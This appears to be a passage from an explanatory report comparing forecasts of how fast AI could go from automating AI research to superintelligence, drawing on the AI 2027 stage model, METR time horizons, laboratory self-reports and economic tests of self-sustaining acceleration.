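| Situational Awareness, 2024 | AI that does all AI research | a decade of progress in algorithms | 1 year or less | none given |
| Davidson, early 2025 | AI that does all AI research | three years of ordinary AI progress | 50% chance within a year | none given |
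| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | AI better than the best coder | AI far better than the best person at every cognitive task | about 1 year | 3 months to over 70 years (80% interval) |
| Lifland, December 2025 | AI that does all the coding | AI far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task | between 1 and 3 years | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |

Only the first, fourth and fifth rows end at superintelligence. The other two end after a fixed amount of progress, which may not be enough to get there.

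The bar for superintelligence in the last two rows is also lower than "far better" might suggest. An AI counts as superintelligent if its lead over the best professional, measured in doublings, is twice the best professional's lead over the median one. For example, if the best researcher learns 3.25 times as much as the median researcher from the same computing power, a superintelligent AI would have to learn about ten times as much as the best researcher. Anyone who sets a higher bar should expect a longer takeoff.

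### How the AI 2027 forecast works

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the takeoff into three stages between four AI systems. The first system is a superhuman coder, which does the coding for AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human coder. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best person. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than anyone at AI research, and the fourth is superintelligent at everything.

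For each stage, they first estimate how long people would need without help from AI or any increase in the computing power used for training. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the stage.

| Stage | Time people would need | Speed-up from AI | Median time with AI | Low end with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4 months | 15% chance of no time |
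| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months | 15 days |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months | 4 days |

The medians come from a simulation in which the speed-up rises gradually during each stage. A simple formula comes close to them. If people would need *H* years, and the speed-up rises from *a* to *b* by the same percentage with each equal portion of the work, the stage takes

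H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

years. For the second stage this is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.3 years, and for the third it is 0.16 years. Both agree with the simulation. The formula gives 0.4 years for the first stage, slightly more than the simulation's 0.3, because it leaves out the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

The three medians add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is about a year, because each stage could take far longer than its median. For example, the 80% interval for the time people would need to complete the third stage runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

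Kokotajlo and Lifland say that much of this is educated guesswork. They estimated how much a superhuman researcher would speed up progress in three ways. Multiplying the separate advantages gave a factor of 417, while two methods based on surveys gave 26 and 24. They settled on 25 because 417 felt too high and they trusted the surveys more.

The 19 years in the second stage also depend heavily on an earlier guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes 10 years of research at the 2025 pace to automate a median researcher and 5 more to match the best one, so the total grows by half, from 10 years to 15. The second stage is twice as large as the step from median to best, so the total has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, or 19 more years. If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the total would double from 10 years to 20 and then have to double twice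 more, to 80. The second stage would then take people 60 years, and the formula would give 11 months with AI instead of four.

### Why the newer model is slower

The December model focuses on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. AI Futures expects progress after full automation to depend mainly on taste, because better coding helps less and less once the supply of chips limits how many experiments a lab can run.

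Better taste lets AI make progress faster, which in turn improves its taste, but ideas also get harder to find. To see which effect is stronger, AI Futures estimated how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take if only taste improved. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before, while in the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer. The doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the older forecast.

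The forecast changed mainly because AI Futures lowered its estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. It based the new estimate on how fast AI has moved through the human range on various measures in the past. People did nearly all the research behind that progress, so it is an imperfect guide to how fast AI will move through the range after it takes over the research. But the new estimate does draw on records of real progress, and the older forecast had little such evidence for this step.

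In the new model, a takeoff can still happen with slower doublings because the model also includes growth in the number of chips. The outcomes range from a takeoff within months of developing a superhuman AI researcher to one that stalls until more computing power arrives.

Lifland then adjusted the results for things the model leaves out. The model's estimate was a 26% chance of getting from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under a year, and he raised it to 30%. He raised the chance of under three years from 43% to 60%, partly because AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. He thinks research might also shift towards ideas that need fewer experiments.

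Daniel Kokotajlo holds a similar view but leans further towards a fast takeoff. He suspects that takeoff could be extremely fast if human-level AI arrives late, because the world would have built up vast computing power by then. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates, and in December he expected little evidence about takeoff to emerge over the following year. He thinks disagreements over how to model takeoff matter more for now than the exact numbers that go into the model.

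### Does anyone expect days?

Davidson's 2023 estimate goes no lower than a month. Kokotajlo and Lifland give about a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives within three months of the superhuman coder, so their chance of it arriving within a few days must be smaller.

A short takeoff is more likely if it is measured from a later stage. A superhuman AI researcher is closer to most definitions of human-level AI, and two stages remain after it. At the low ends in the table, those two stages would take about 18 days in total. Kokotajlo and Lifland give each of those low ends, or anything shorter, only about a 10% chance. They also give about a 10% chance of getting from a superintelligent AI researcher to the finishing line within four days. But a superintelligent AI researcher is already far better than people at AI research, so most of what people mean by takeoff has happened by that point.

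Kokotajlo and Lifland contributed to both of the detailed forecasts and borrowed parts of their approach from Davidson, so these forecasts don't amount to independent agreement that a takeoff of days is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues point out that none of the field's forecasts has a known outcome yet, so nobody can check whether these forecasters tend to be right. They recommend that independent researchers test the influential takeoff models as rigorously as climate models.

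The history of the *AI 2027* models shows why this would help. When AI Futures revised its separate model of when AI will automate coding, it found a bug and a hidden assumption that software research doesn't get harder. The revised median was about five years later, and about two of those years came from changes to how the model handles AI's help with research before coding is automated. A mistake of that size could easily change a takeoff forecast from months to years, or from years to months.

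The models also barely cover the kind of sudden breakthrough Yudkowsky worries about. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson acknowledged that in his report he mostly assumed this wouldn't happen. If someone invented a new kind of AI that worked much better than today's neural networks, estimates based on computing power and past progress might no longer apply.

### What surveys can add

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour is 69 years after the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Full automation also depends on how quickly businesses adopt the machines, so the gap is not a forecast of takeoff. Subtracting one survey date from another is also unreliable. Sarma and colleagues report that different wording can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is longer than any of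 the central estimates in the table.

In a March 2024 survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI would improve if a company had 30 AI copies of every member of staff, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 times to 20 times, with a typical answer of about 5.

Thirty copies working 30 times as fast would do 900 times as much work. With λ set to 1.40, the growth equation gives almost 14,000 times the pace. The people who run the experiments seem to expect much less. Five people are a tiny sample, and they answered before AI did much of their work, but their answers support Trammell's view that the usual equations exaggerate what a sudden, large increase in researchers could achieve.

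Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the typical answer, because the question covered all AI progress and they wanted the effect on software alone. They then multiplied the result by 2.5, because their superhuman researchers would all be as good as the best employee. This gave a factor of 24, one of the two survey-based estimates behind their figure of 25.

### METR's time horizons

The most widely used measure of progress towards a takeoff is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when an AI can complete it half the time. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, and the other two are later measurements.

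| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards, but every 89 days from 2024. Two months later, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Other estimates since then are a little slower. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires AI to succeed 80% of the time.

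Chan and colleagues say that tentative extrapolations of trends like this suggest AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If we start from 12-hour tasks in February 2026, a doubling time of seven months leads to tasks of about five working weeks by the end of June 2028. A doubling time of four months leads to tasks of about nine working months, and one of 89 days leads to tasks of more than four working years.

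Kokotajlo thinks the recent acceleration is more likely to be a result of increased reinforcement learning than an early sign of AI speeding up its own development. In 2024, companies began to use far more computing power for this kind of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They can't keep increasing its share of training at the same rate once it makes up most of the total, so he expected progress to slow again. He also noted that progress on other benchmarks sped up at about the same time, including ones where he had no other reason to expect it.

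METR may not be able to measure further progress. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that limit. Longer tasks are expensive to make because METR also has to pay skilled people to complete them. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have largely stopped measuring horizons by 2027. In that case, people might be unable to tell steady exponential growth from the start of a takeoff.

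Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would mostly help to predict when a takeoff will start, not how fast it will go. A time horizon of a month means that AI can do tasks that take a person a month. It doesn't show how long the AI needs to do them, or how much better the next system will be if AI designs it.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads". Chan and colleagues describe this as work AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision,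 and say the share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

This rise is very fast, but its effect on the speed of research could still be small. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland warn against relying too much on this kind of calculation. If AI chose much better experiments, progress could more than double even if people took just as long to run them. The share of work that AI leads could therefore overstate or understate its effect, depending on which part of the work AI does.

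OpenAI's results are also mixed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

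Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have been flat. If he is right, a model can improve greatly on public benchmarks without getting much better at the work that would start a takeoff.

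Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have independently found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts did. An automated system has also generated a research idea, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. But workshops can have lower standards than the main conference, and a few successes don't show how often such systems fail.

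The laboratories take nearly all of these internal measurements themselves, and they stand to gain from looking advanced. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. Outsiders can't easily check the result because the relevant projects, failures and corrections are inside the company. Chan and colleagues call the published figures incomplete and uneven, and recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports to officials and independent auditors.

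### Is AI already accelerating itself?

Companies are also hiring more people and buying more chips, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI has started a self-sustaining process. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, July 2026) uses a stricter test, under which acceleration is self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and the computing power used for training.

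For example, suppose a laboratory stops hiring people and buying chips today. If each new model keeps arriving sooner than the last or bringing a larger improvement, the laboratory passes the test. It fails if progress stays at the same pace or slows down, even if AI writes all of its code.

According to Chan and colleagues, work by Cunningham and colleagues indicates that the productivity gains from AI haven't reached the level needed to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. An explosion driven by software requires self-sustaining acceleration, but that alone wouldn't make it very fast, because the acceleration could sustain itself at only a few percent a year.

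Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to a software intelligence explosion and that existing evidence is consistent with it. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. Their evidence is strongest on diminishing returns, where the historical estimates mostly favour acceleration. They find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion, and no direct evidence on delays from training runs and similar steps.

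Training data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on training data generated by AI.

They also estimate how quickly a fully automated workforce could grow as better software makes AI cheaper to run. They say that even at today's pace, the workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The cost of running AI at a given level has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take about eight months to two years, or somewhat longer if we count only the savings from software.

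Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into "months or less". That definition covers a takeoff lasting days, but their evidence does not suggest one that fast. Their 17-month calculation ends with progress about ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would still take about five weeks.

### What today's pace can and can't tell us

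We can learn more from measurements of current progress about how a takeoff might begin than about how fast it might become. Suppose software efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months when AI takes over the research. The table shows what happens if each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, and what happens if each takes 20% longer. The 20% figure comes from the median case in the AI Futures model, which uses a different measure of progress, so the comparison is only an illustration.

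| | Each doubling 76% as long | Each doubling 20% longer |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.4 months |
| Time for ten doublings | about 18 months | almost 10 years |

The two are identical after the first doubling and differ by two months after the second, a gap that could be hard to detect if the measurements are noisy or new models come out only every few months. Yet one takes a year and a half to make software a thousand times as efficient, while the other takes almost a decade.

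Today's figures also come from a period when people still do much of the research. They can't show what happens when millions of AIs replace a few thousand human researchers, because no company has tried it. If automation is gradual, some of its effect should appear beforehand, as shorter doubling times or larger improvements from each new model. If it is sudden, the pace could change sharply within a few months, and the figures from just before would be a poor guide.

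The most useful experiment would hold staff and chips constant and measure how much research speeds up as AI does more of it. Outsiders can't run it because they don't know how companies divide their spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues say governments should obtain those figures, along with better measurements of how much training runs and experiments slow research.
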